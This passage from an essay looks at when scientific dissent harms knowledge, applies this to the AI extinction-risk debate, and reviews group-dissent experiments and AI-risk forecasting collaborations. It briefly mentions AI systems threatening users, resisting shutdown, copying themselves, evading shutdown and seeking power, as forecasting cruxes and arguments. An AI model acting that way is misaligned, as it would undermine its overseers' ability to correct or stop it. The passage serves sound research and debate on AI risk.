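If values legitimately affect how much evidence people demand, it becomes harder to accuse anyone of bias. Biddle and Leuschner discuss this problem using research on bisphenol A. Ninety percent of government-funded studies of low doses found a link with ill health, and none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry's researchers had used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen, although bisphenol A is dangerous because it resembles oestrogen. They might have defended this as their own way of balancing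 false alarms against missed dangers. Biddle and Leuschner, following the philosopher Torsten Wilholt, answer that toxicologists had agreed to choose animals that react to the kind of substance under test. These researchers broke that standard, which made their work biased and not just cautious.

### Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions

Biddle and Leuschner call the risk of a false positive a producer risk when the harm would fall mainly on an industry, and the risk of a false negative a public risk when it would fall mainly on everyone else. They count dissent from a hypothesis, H, as epistemically detrimental, meaning that it hinders the growth of knowledge, if it meets all of these conditions:

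1. "The non-epistemic consequences of wrongly rejecting H are likely to be severe." That covers harms such as deaths and floods, as opposed to mere ignorance.
2. "The dissenting research that constitutes the objection violates established conventional standards." The choice of rats is an example.
3. "The dissenting research involves intolerance for producer risks at the expense of public risks." In plainer words, the dissenters guard an industry against false alarms by exposing the public to real dangers.
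4. "Producer risks and public risks fall largely upon different parties." A firm that would be the main victim of its own mistake would not meet this condition.

The philosopher Boaz Miller points out in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* that the tobacco campaign meets all four conditions. People fell ill and died, the research was dubious, the companies profited at the expense of public health, and the public bore most of the harm.

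Biddle and Leuschner defend judging damage to knowledge by who gets hurt. They give the example of someone who uses shoddy research to attack Einstein's claim that simultaneity is relative. This does almost no damage, because no industry stands to gain from it and nobody will summon physicists before Congress to defend Einstein. Bad research becomes an obstacle when rich and powerful people have a reason to promote it. Biddle and Leuschner concede that this is a fact about present-day society, and that under better rules the same research might hinder nobody.

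### Objections and repairs

The four conditions are meant to be sufficient but not necessary, so dissent that fails to meet one of them may still be harmful. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann think the conditions miss too much harmful dissent to be useful. In *The Fight against Doubt* (2018), as Miller reports, they point to people who deny that HIV causes AIDS and people who question the safety of childhood vaccines. Both groups oppose the financial interests of drug companies, so neither sacrifices the public to protect producers. Even climate denial doesn't fit neatly, because it hurts companies that sell alternative energy. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also object to the condition about standards, since the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken one.

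Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, tries to save the four conditions by relaxing them. He treats each as a matter of degree and judges them together, rather than requiring dissent to meet all four, so very poor research with very serious consequences can count as harmful even when no producer benefits. This accounts for the HIV case, but it also leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies the conditions, who may rate dissent they already dislike as more harmful.

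Le Bihan and Amadi (2016), in *Epistemically Detrimental Dissent*, drop half of the original idea, arguing that hidden agendas and severe consequences make harmful dissent easier to produce but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. In their view, dissent becomes harmful when skewed science is spread effectively to the public. That seems right about the hockey stick papers, which would have mattered little without attention from newspapers and congressmen.

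Miller rewrites the conditions and treats dissent as inappropriate if it fails any one of three:

- **Political legitimacy.** The dissenters must develop their view, and get governments to act on it, by a legitimate process. Massive lobbying would break this rule.
- **Fairness.** The risks, harms and benefits of accepting the dissent must fall fairly on different groups.
- **Workable evidential thresholds.** The dissenters must demand an amount of evidence that allows meaningful claims, and must not knowingly rule out some results in advance.

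Miller illustrates the rule on evidence with an experiment on genetically modified corn. After eight days, almost all the ladybirds that ate it were dead. The researcher, who worked for industry, then ran another experiment, stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe. Miller allows standards to vary somewhat. Scientists usually announce an effect only when chance alone would produce such a result less than 5 percent of the time. A threshold of 7 percent might be reasonable for a suspected poison, but at 45 percent they would mostly be reporting results that were due to chance.

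One objection to the fairness condition is that an unfair view may still be true. Miller answers that research involves value judgements, so bad values produce unreliable claims. This is convincing for a study whose design favours the company that paid for it, but much less so for a purely factual question, such as whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, because the answer does not depend on who would bear the losses.

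Fairness is also hard to apply when the two sides predict different harms. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS say the drugs cause the symptoms, so they think treatment exposes patients to an unfair risk. Miller's solution is to rely on whichever view is more likely to be based on knowledge. He looks for evidence from a variety of methods, agreement among people of different backgrounds and politics, and researchers who mean the same things by the same terms. The medical consensus on HIV arguably has all three.

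Even a reliable test would not settle how to treat the people who fail it. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann call it "both misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to public policy. Without a reliable test, penalties will also fall on useful dissenters and frighten others into silence, which is the harm Biddle and Leuschner describe. Nash, in *On the Political Costs of Scientific Dissent*, stresses the harm of doing nothing, because some public statements about science leave many non-experts with false beliefs. Miller thinks it may be better to address the causes of bad dissent than to target the dissenters, but that citizens and officials still need to know whom to trust.

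### Are AI sceptics like climate deniers?

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares people who doubt the dangers of AI with people who deny climate change. He says tobacco and oil companies have shown that an industry will not admit its product is dangerous, and that AI researchers with careers and stock options at stake are in the same position. Climate change denial delayed government action, and he fears denial of AI risk will do the same, with less time to recover.

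The comparison works only if there is a consensus to deny. Yampolskiy finds one "in the AI Safety community, and beyond it", and cites open letters with thousands of signatures. But the consensus he describes is that AI risks deserve attention and resources. This is a far weaker claim than that catastrophe is likely, and a sceptic about extinction could accept it. He also sets aside the opinions of most AI researchers because, he argues, expertise in building AI is not expertise in its safety. There is some truth in that, but many people go into AI safety because they are already worried, so a count that leaves out everyone else will find agreement. Yampolskiy himself quotes a 2009 panel of AI experts who were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, so people warning of one would have been the dissenters on that panel.

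He defines his terms more carefully, reserving "denial" for people who reject the risks of existing systems. He calls doubt about superintelligence "skepticism" because the evidence about it is weaker and nobody can yet test such a system. He also describes the skeptics as smart and ethical. They have often been ruder to people who warn about AI, and he collects their insults, including "crypto-religious" and "paranoid".

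Seth Baum has written about how scepticism towards superintelligence could become a political tool. Yampolskiy cites him and adopts his distinction between intellectual scepticism, which aims at the truth, and politicised scepticism, which has some other purpose. Baum also suggests that people may resist the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of self-worth. That may be true of some, but people who warn about superintelligence may also enjoy feeling that their work will save the world, and neither feeling is evidence about what AI will do.

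Falsely accusing critics of denial may further erode public trust in science, according to *On allegations of invasive species denialism*, a paper about a similar dispute in ecology. The paper adds that denial is hard to tell from criticism when the critics come from another discipline. Critics of AI risk include psychologists, linguists and economists, so the warning applies here too.

### Applying the criteria in both directions

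We can test a sceptic against the four conditions by letting H be the claim that advanced AI carries a substantial risk of existential catastrophe. Wrongly rejecting H would be disastrous, but that alone cannot count for much, because the same is true of any prediction of disaster, however foolish. Huang and Sacks arguably show intolerance for producer risks when they oppose restraint, whereas LeCun fears centralised control because he worries about the power of large companies. Investors would keep the profits from reckless development, while everyone, including the investors, would share the risk of death. The condition about standards is hard to apply, because no community has an established method for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened, and so it is hard to say that a sceptic has violated one.

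In a sceptical university department or at the White House, the warner is the dissenter, and H might be the claim that companies can safely go on developing AI at full speed. Wrongly rejecting H could also lead to deaths by delaying new medicines. But a warner who wants to halt development is hardly protecting producers, so the condition about producer risks does not apply to him, however careless his research is. The main exception would be a warner whose large employer wants rules that smaller rivals could not afford. As written, the conditions can classify a careless sceptic's dissent as harmful, but almost never a careless warner's, just as they miss critics of vaccines. Miller's fairness condition is more even-handed because it also covers the patients who would wait longer for treatment if the warner were wrong.

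Yet the two sides predict different harms, and Miller's way of settling such conflicts does not work here because neither position has the marks of a consensus based on knowledge. The two sides use words like "superintelligence" in different senses, the evidence about extinction does not come from many independent methods, and surveys show AI researchers divided. Paetkau's scores do not help much either, since an assessor who expects catastrophe will score the consequences of scepticism as severe, and one who does not will score the consequences of delay as severe. In climate science, critics of the hockey stick papers could point to a rule about discarding data that the discipline already accepted, whereas the dispute over extinction is partly about which rules to accept.

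The criteria are more useful for narrow claims. A lab that wants to show its model cannot help anyone build a weapon might test it with weak prompts and little time, which would be like testing bisphenol A on rats that are insensitive to it. A researcher who wants to warn people about AI might run a thousand conversations with a model and publish only the one where it threatened somebody. Other researchers can recognise both as bad practice even if they disagree about the risk of extinction.

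Miller's rule about evidence also applies to people's arguments. A sceptic who will accept only a catastrophe as evidence of danger will not learn of the danger in time. Someone who warns of danger makes the opposite mistake if he takes a model's bad behaviour as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. Good behaviour may be weak evidence of safety, but he should be able to name some result that would lower his estimate of the danger.

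### Accusations about money and motive

In public, both sides often discuss each other's motives. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He says it has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people cannot understand, and that the supposed danger of those inventions is part of the myth. He cites Bender, who objects to how the news media decide who counts as an expert on AI. Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She also thinks the warnings distract from present harms.

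Companies do publicise the dangers of their own products, and this plausibly makes the products sound impressive. But marketing is a poor explanation for the warnings in general. Ball himself notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published such warnings in 2014 and that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has spent his career defending workers, also accepts the danger. A guest on Bender's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, complained that he had "bought it hook, line, and sinker", but even if he is gullible, he isn't marketing AI.

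Ball also says that the industry now seems to believe its own myth, which makes deliberate deceit less likely. He says the real counter-argument is about the framing of the debate, "not about the numbers or probabilities". That is a fair objection to how journalists choose their experts, but it leaves open whether the experts are right. Bender's word "unsubstantiated" is a criticism of the claims themselves. If a company says its model is dangerously powerful but offers no proof, people have good reason to doubt the claim, whatever the company's motive.

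Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, blames the panic on a different group, the effective altruists, whose philosophy is to do the most good and many of whom worry about AI. The Free Press Journal reported in September 2026 that he says they want to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. His example is Sam Bankman-Fried, who promised to spend his cryptocurrency fortune protecting humanity and then went to prison for stealing billions of dollars from customers. That case shows that a man can use noble language to cover fraud, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous, and it is very little evidence about the honesty of other people in the movement. Palantir also sells AI software, so anyone who discounts arguments because of the speaker's interests would have to discount Sankar's. The economist Tyler Cowen's argument in the same debate,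 that slower development would not necessarily be safer, is more useful because others can check it without knowing anything about him.

Opponents of regulation have also been organised. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on Twitter (now X) and identify dozens of accounts that attacked safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the accounts had ties to the White House, to industry-backed political groups such as Leading The Future, or to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this political advocacy.

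Johnston's evidence is better than Sankar's because he names accounts and counts their posts, but it doesn't prove that anyone coordinated them. People who dislike the safety movement would have had something to say in the week Coxon resigned, with or without instructions. Because Johnston searched for hostile posts, we also can't use his sample to estimate how much of the wider scepticism comes from people with a financial interest. He acknowledges that some of the most active critics had no known ties to the industry and that safety groups are well funded too.

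Those groups also work on their message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area where a panel discussed how to talk to regular people about AI catastrophe. That is reasonable, since anyone who sincerely believed in the danger would want to explain it well. According to Le Bihan and Amadi, effective publicity does harm only when the science behind it is skewed. The same standard should apply to industry groups, but people do not always apply it evenly. In a forum discussion of *In DC a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a commenter complained that a reporter treated industry lobbying as normal and philanthropy for AI safety as possibly nefarious.

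A financial interest matters most when we have to take someone's word. Outsiders cannot inspect an unreleased model, so if its maker says it is safe or frighteningly capable, they should ask what the maker gains by saying so and discount the claim until someone independent has checked it. But anyone can examine the reasoning in LeCun's argument that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, or in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a superintelligence would defeat its controls. A financial interest would not make that reasoning any better or worse.

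## Laboratory experiments on dissent in groups

A group can learn whether a critic is right by examining his reasoning. Even a critic who is wrong may help the group if hearing him makes the other members more willing to disagree or leads them to think more thoroughly. Psychologists have tested for this second benefit since the 1950s by planting an actor with a contrary opinion in a small group or by bringing together people who already disagree.

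### How one ally weakens a majority

Solomon Asch asked groups of seven to nine male students which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. All but one of the students in each group secretly worked for him, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud. The remaining student answered near the end, after hearing most of the others. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) reports that the 123 students tested this way gave the wrong answer in 36.8 percent of those 12 rounds. People who do the task alone make mistakes less than 1 percent of the time.

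*Manufacturing Pessimism* objects that accounts of Asch's experiment usually stress the students who gave in, although about two-thirds of the answers were independent. About a quarter of the students never gave in. Of the rest, some told Asch afterwards that they had decided they must be wrong, while others had suspected that the majority were blindly following the first speaker but went along anyway. If AI researchers behave similarly, a unanimous show of hands is weaker evidence of what they think than a unanimous secret ballot.

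Students gave the wrong answer 3.6 percent of the time when they faced one opponent, 13.6 percent with two, and 31.8 percent with three. Larger majorities, of up to 15, added little. Unanimity mattered much more than the size of the majority. When one other person in the room gave correct answers, students made only a quarter as many errors. A dissenter helped even when he was wrong. In another version, the majority chose a moderately wrong line and a lone dissenter chose a worse one. Errors fell to 9 percent, and none of the students who erred copied the dissenter. His answer gave them no useful information, but it apparently made disagreeing with the majority easier.

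In one version of the experiment, the ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. Students' errors then rose to about the level of those who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally left the room for an appointment instead.

The basic result has held up well. A meta-analysis by Bond and Smith found an average error rate of 25 percent across 44 close replications, according to *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023). Franzen and Mader's own experiment at the University of Bern had 210 participants, each facing five actors. The error rate was 33 percent, and it fell to 25 percent among participants who received one Swiss franc for every correct answer.

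Payment may increase conformity, rather than reduce it, when the question is hard. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which 90 people did eyewitness tasks while two actors gave wrong answers. The chance of winning $20 roughly halved conformity on easy tasks but increased it on difficult ones. The sample was small, but the finding makes sense because people who are unsure of their own judgement have good reason to rely on other people's, especially when a mistake would have serious consequences. Forecasting the effects of superintelligence is much harder than comparing lines, so high stakes could make AI researchers conform more.

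Franzen and Mader also asked their participants yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. When the actors all said that trade unions should have more power, 72 percent of participants agreed, compared with 29 percent when the actors all said no. The average gap over five such questions was 38 percentage points, which Franzen and Mader consider very close to the result for lines. But the actors pushed one group towards yes and the other towards no, so the effect in each direction was probably about half as large as the gap. Because everyone answered aloud, the experiment can't show whether anybody's opinion changed.

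### How a consistent minority persuades

Serge Moscovici reversed Asch's design by putting the actors in the minority. In 1969 he and two colleagues showed 36 blue slides to groups of four real participants and two actors. The study had 172 participants, according to the study notes in Coggle's *Moscovici et al 1969 Minority Influence*. When the actors called every slide green, 8.4 percent of participants' answers were green, compared with 1.3 percent when the actors called a third of the slides blue. Macmillan's *Minority Influence*, a textbook chapter, reports that 32 percent of participants said green at least once with the consistent actors, 8 percent with the inconsistent ones, and less than 1 percent with no actors. A consistent minority could therefore persuade some people of something plainly false, but most participants never called a slide green.

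A minority can change its answers and still be consistent if the changes follow a clear pattern. Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* describes a 1974 variation by Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki in which the minority's answers changed from slide to slide. The minority had no influence when its answers had no obvious pattern, but it influenced responses on about a fifth of trials when its answers followed the brightness of the slides. A sceptic who raises his estimate of AI risk after a serious incident and lowers it after a reassuring test should not lose influence, as long as others can see what his answers depend on.

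Dissenters in a minority may also persuade people who do not admit it. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) recall that the actors in the 1969 experiment changed participants' private as well as public responses. In a follow-up, they asked participants what colour they saw on a white screen after each slide had gone. Participants' answers shifted when they believed that the actor who called the slides green belonged to a minority. Other psychologists have had trouble reproducing this result. A 1994 meta-analysis by Wendy Wood and colleagues provides better evidence, finding that minorities had more effect on people's private answers to related questions than on what they said in public.

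Moscovici thought that minorities and majorities influence people in different ways. Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, treat both as the same process, in which influence depends on how many people hold the view, how near they are and how strong they are, which includes their status. This theory helps explain why two actors had only a small effect on four participants. It also implies that the head of a research team will sway colleagues more than a new employee who makes the same objection, even though status doesn't make the objection any better.

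### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how dissent affects the way people think, even when it does not persuade them. Her review *Minority Influence Theory* argues that people who hear dissent search for more information and consider more options, which she calls divergent thinking, and on balance make better decisions. In a 1987 experiment she ran with Julianne Kwan, people looked for words in strings of letters. Those who heard that a majority had read the letters backwards mostly copied that method, while those who heard that a minority had done so read forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more words.

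Nemeth also questioned the usual brainstorming rule that people must not criticise each other's ideas. In her experiment, groups encouraged to debate and criticise generally produced more ideas than groups that followed the rule.

A group without a dissenter can appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against its preferred option whatever he thinks of it. Nemeth tested whether this works as well as sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the experiment in an extract from her book. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and learned that two others, like her, favoured a low amount. In some groups, another member, Person B, also favoured a low amount. In others he argued for a high amount, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The experimenters had written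 everyone's arguments beforehand, so the devil's advocate and the sincere dissenter used the same words. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts, and the researchers separated original ideas from paraphrases of what others had said.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes an earlier comparison of assigned and sincere dissent, in which a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held rather than reconsider it. The paper's own experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions that people proposed. A sincere dissenter produced better results than a devil's advocate, whether participants knew that the advocate agreed with the position he was arguing, knew that he disagreed with it, or did not know what he thought. If this holds generally, a safety team that has a real sceptic should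 not make her its official sceptic, because her colleagues may then take her objections less seriously even though she means them.

In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending. A devil's advocate can list objections but has no reason to care whether the answers are good.

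Other researchers view the technique more favorably. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, write that artificial dissent improves group decisions, and cite reviews by Schwenk and by Katzenstein. But Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, cites Katzenstein for the view that the evidence is mixed. The outcome may depend on what researchers measure. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared devil's advocacy in 25 groups with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two plans based on opposite assumptions. The groups with devil's advocates produced better assumptions but took longer to make their plans.

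A devil's advocate can be better than no dissent but worse than a sincere dissenter. *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, supports the comparison with sincere dissent. The participants were 201 employees and managers, rather than students, who worked in groups of three. Some groups had a real disagreement and some had a devil's advocate. Groups tend to choose information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did.

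### When each member knows something different

More thorough thinking is useful only if it leads to better decisions. Psychologists test whether it does with a hidden profile, a task in which the group has enough information to find the best option but no single member does.

Suppose three researchers must choose between two systems for monitoring an AI agent. All three know that system A is cheap and fast. Each also knows one advantage of system B from her own tests. One found that it misses fewer attacks, another that it raises fewer false alarms, and the third that it is harder to disable. If every advantage matters equally, each researcher prefers A, because she knows two advantages of A and only one of B. Together they know two advantages of A and three of B, so they should choose B. If they vote before sharing what they know, they will unanimously pick the worse system. To avoid that,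 they have to tell each other facts that count against their own preference.

Groups often miss the best option when the information needed to identify it is divided among their members. In the 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus that introduced the task, 83 percent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18 percent did when the information was divided. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups with full information. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues give several reasons. Groups often start negotiating over their preferences before they have discussed the facts. Facts that everybody knows are more likely to come up, because more people can mention them. People also prefer to mention facts that support their own choice.

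Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether disagreement helps by having 135 groups of three students choose a pilot for an airline. The best of the four candidates had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only some of these points: three good and three bad for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each rival. Students studied their information and stated a preference, then joined a group that had to decide unanimously.

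| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one member preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

A further 19 groups had all the information from the start, and every one of them chose correctly.

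Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71 percent of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 percent for groups that agreed. In one group that agreed, the members mentioned no facts and only told each other whom they preferred before deciding. The extra discussion brought out more information about the best candidate, which seems to be why even a dissenter who was wrong could help. It made little difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with one another.

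The benefit of having one member who was right is well supported, although 16 of those 42 groups still chose badly. The benefit of disagreement among people who were all wrong is less certain: it is between 3 and 35 percentage points, by a rough calculation from the table. The experimenters also could not assign people to groups entirely at random, because they needed particular combinations of preferences.

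Earlier experiments were less encouraging. Stasser and Titus gave some groups information that was meant to divide them, and these did no better than groups whose information pointed to one wrong answer (12 percent chose correctly, against 24 percent). But at most 15 of the 57 groups had the preferences the experimenters intended. In a 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and colleagues, groups with a single dissenter succeeded 5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for groups whose three members all disagreed with one another. But there were only three options, so when all three members disagreed, one of them was already right.

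Discussion can also make a group less accurate. In 2021 the forecasting researchers Ike Silver, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock published two experiments in which 211 teams estimated quantities such as distances, dates and stock prices. Discussion tended to help when the more accurate members had been more confident beforehand, probably because groups listen to confident people. This is a concern for debates about extinction, because nobody has been able to learn from past results how confident to be.

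### What dissent costs the dissenter

People who help a group by disagreeing may suffer for it. In a 1951 experiment, Stanley Schachter placed three actors in discussion groups. One always disagreed with the majority, one disagreed at first and then came to agree, and one agreed throughout. Members addressed more and more remarks to the persistent dissenter as the discussion went on, but the more cohesive groups eventually rejected him. A dissenter who gets a lot of attention in a meeting may still be losing his colleagues' goodwill.

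Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that in natural groups real dissent is also likely to cause conflict, weaken cohesion and lead some people to withdraw from the work. They note that members of organisations often keep contrary views to themselves, whereas the participants in their own study did not have the same reasons to stay silent. The group gets most of the benefit of dissent while the dissenter bears much of the burden, so a group that relies on individuals being brave enough to speak up will probably hear too little dissent.

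Rivalry gives people another reason to keep quiet. In *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, Toma and Butera compared cooperative groups with competitive ones. Members of the competitive groups withheld more of the information that only they had, and were less willing to give up their first preference. Researchers in an AI company work for the same employer, but they may compete for computing power, promotion and credit.

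### From student groups to AI researchers

Most participants in these experiments were students who did not know one another, and the sessions were short. The pilot experiment took about 100 minutes, and participants had a chance to win a music voucher. Nobody had published an opinion on the subject or could lose a job over it. Franzen and Mader say it is an open question whether pressure to conform is stronger among people who know each other or whether friends find dissent more acceptable. We can also learn little from the experiments about what happens when the same person raises the same objection every month for three years. Experiments on working scientific teams are rare, and adversarial collaborations between AI experts are a more direct test of whether specialists with settled opinions can learn from each other.

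The tasks also had known answers. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told the students in their experiment that one candidate was clearly the best and that the group had enough information to identify him. AI researchers who disagree about extinction have no such assurance. Each of them also has only part of the relevant knowledge, but the students only had to combine facts that everyone accepted, while the researchers often disagree about what counts as evidence.

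The findings are easier to apply to a narrow decision, such as whether a model is safe enough to release to a few customers. Reviewers who first work separately, as the black hole teams did, do not face a unanimous majority. If they all favour release, the lab could add a reviewer who sincerely opposes it or, if it cannot find one, appoint a devil's advocate. It could also ask each reviewer to name a fact that counts against their own recommendation. These steps would take little effort, though they may affect experts less than they affected students.

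## Structured disputes between AI experts and the scoring of their forecasts

Reviewers who have shared all their facts may still disagree, and each must then decide how much weight to give the other's opinion. Philosophers call this peer disagreement when the reviewers are about equally well informed and equally able to judge the question. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Both should become less confident, since at least one has made a mistake and neither has any reason to think it was the other.

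### Conciliating and standing firm

Some philosophers generalise from the restaurant bill and say that peers should conciliate, each moving towards the other's estimate. Adam Elga argued for giving a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own. Thomas Kelly replied that someone who has judged the evidence correctly need not give up her answer because a peer has judged it badly. However, people who have made a mistake usually feel just as sure of their answer as people who haven't.

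People in the AI debate can avoid moving towards their opponents' views by denying that those opponents are peers. The two friends know from earlier dinners that they are equally reliable, but nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions. A warner may think that sceptics do not understand the technology, and a sceptic may think that warners talk mostly to one another. Either could be right. But someone who treats disagreement with him as proof of incompetence will never count anyone who disagrees as a peer.

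People who accept each other as peers still need a rule for combining their estimates. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a warner puts it at 25 percent. The arithmetic mean is about 12.6 percent. They could instead take the geometric mean of their odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not). The sceptic's odds are 1 to 999 and the warner's are 1 to 3. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and the square root of 999 × 3 is about 54.7, so the combined odds are about 1 to 54.7, a probability of about 1.8 percent.

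The arithmetic mean halves the warner's estimate and multiplies the sceptic's by about 125, while the geometric mean changes each person's odds by a factor of about 18. If the sceptic had said one in a million, the arithmetic mean would still be 12.5 percent, but the geometric mean of the odds would give only 0.06 percent. The arithmetic mean therefore favours whoever gives the higher number, while the geometric mean lets one extremely confident sceptic greatly lower the result.

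The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks each of the two people has an even chance of being exactly right. Another advantage of the geometric mean of the odds is that, if both people agree how strongly a new fact counts, they get the same result whether they combine their estimates before or after learning it. The choice of mean can decide policy. A government with a 5 percent threshold for taking precautions would act on the arithmetic mean of 12.6 percent but not on the 1.8 percent that the geometric mean gives.

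### From a tournament to an adversarial collaboration

An adversarial collaboration is a joint study in which people who disagree try to find out why, which averaging their estimates would not explain. Both sides accept the procedure in advance, and a neutral umpire often takes part. Each side has to describe the other's view without caricature. They also agree beforehand on what data would move each of them towards the other's position, which makes an unwelcome result harder to dismiss as irrelevant.

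The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, began with a looser format. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in the tournament between June and October 2022. Some were experts in subjects such as AI or nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events over short periods. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

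Participants mostly failed to persuade one another. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38 percent for the median superforecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander thought persuasion failed because many participants had barely met the arguments about extinction before and needed longer to absorb them. One participant offered another explanation, saying he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

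### The 2023 project

Rosenberg and colleagues tested these explanations in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. They chose the sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, from tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom the organisers expected to put that chance above 10 percent. The organisers began recruiting this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

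The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their view of the main question. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and intervened when written discussions became combative. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics had extra reading and three sessions with AI risk specialists, including one from Google DeepMind.

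The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the organisers defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
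| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so we can't say that they became more worried as a group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six were responding to the news at least as much as to the sceptics. They said they had lowered their estimates because policymakers and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. One of the three went from 60 percent to 30.

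Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their summaries of their opponents' case closely resembled what the opponents wrote. The concerned participants could explain that extinction requires many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard, and the sceptics could explain why an AI with almost any goal might seek resources and resist being switched off. Still, some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics.

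### Looking for evidence that would change minds

The organisers and participants thought of about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which will have an answer by the end of 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what they would think of the main question if it happened. The table gives the median answers for five of these events, one of which concerns METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

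| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: sceptics | Chance of the event: concerned | Chance of catastrophe if it happens: sceptics | Chance of catastrophe if it happens: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| A developer tries to disable its own costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | 0.2% | 30% |
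| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree that alignment is solved in principle | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |

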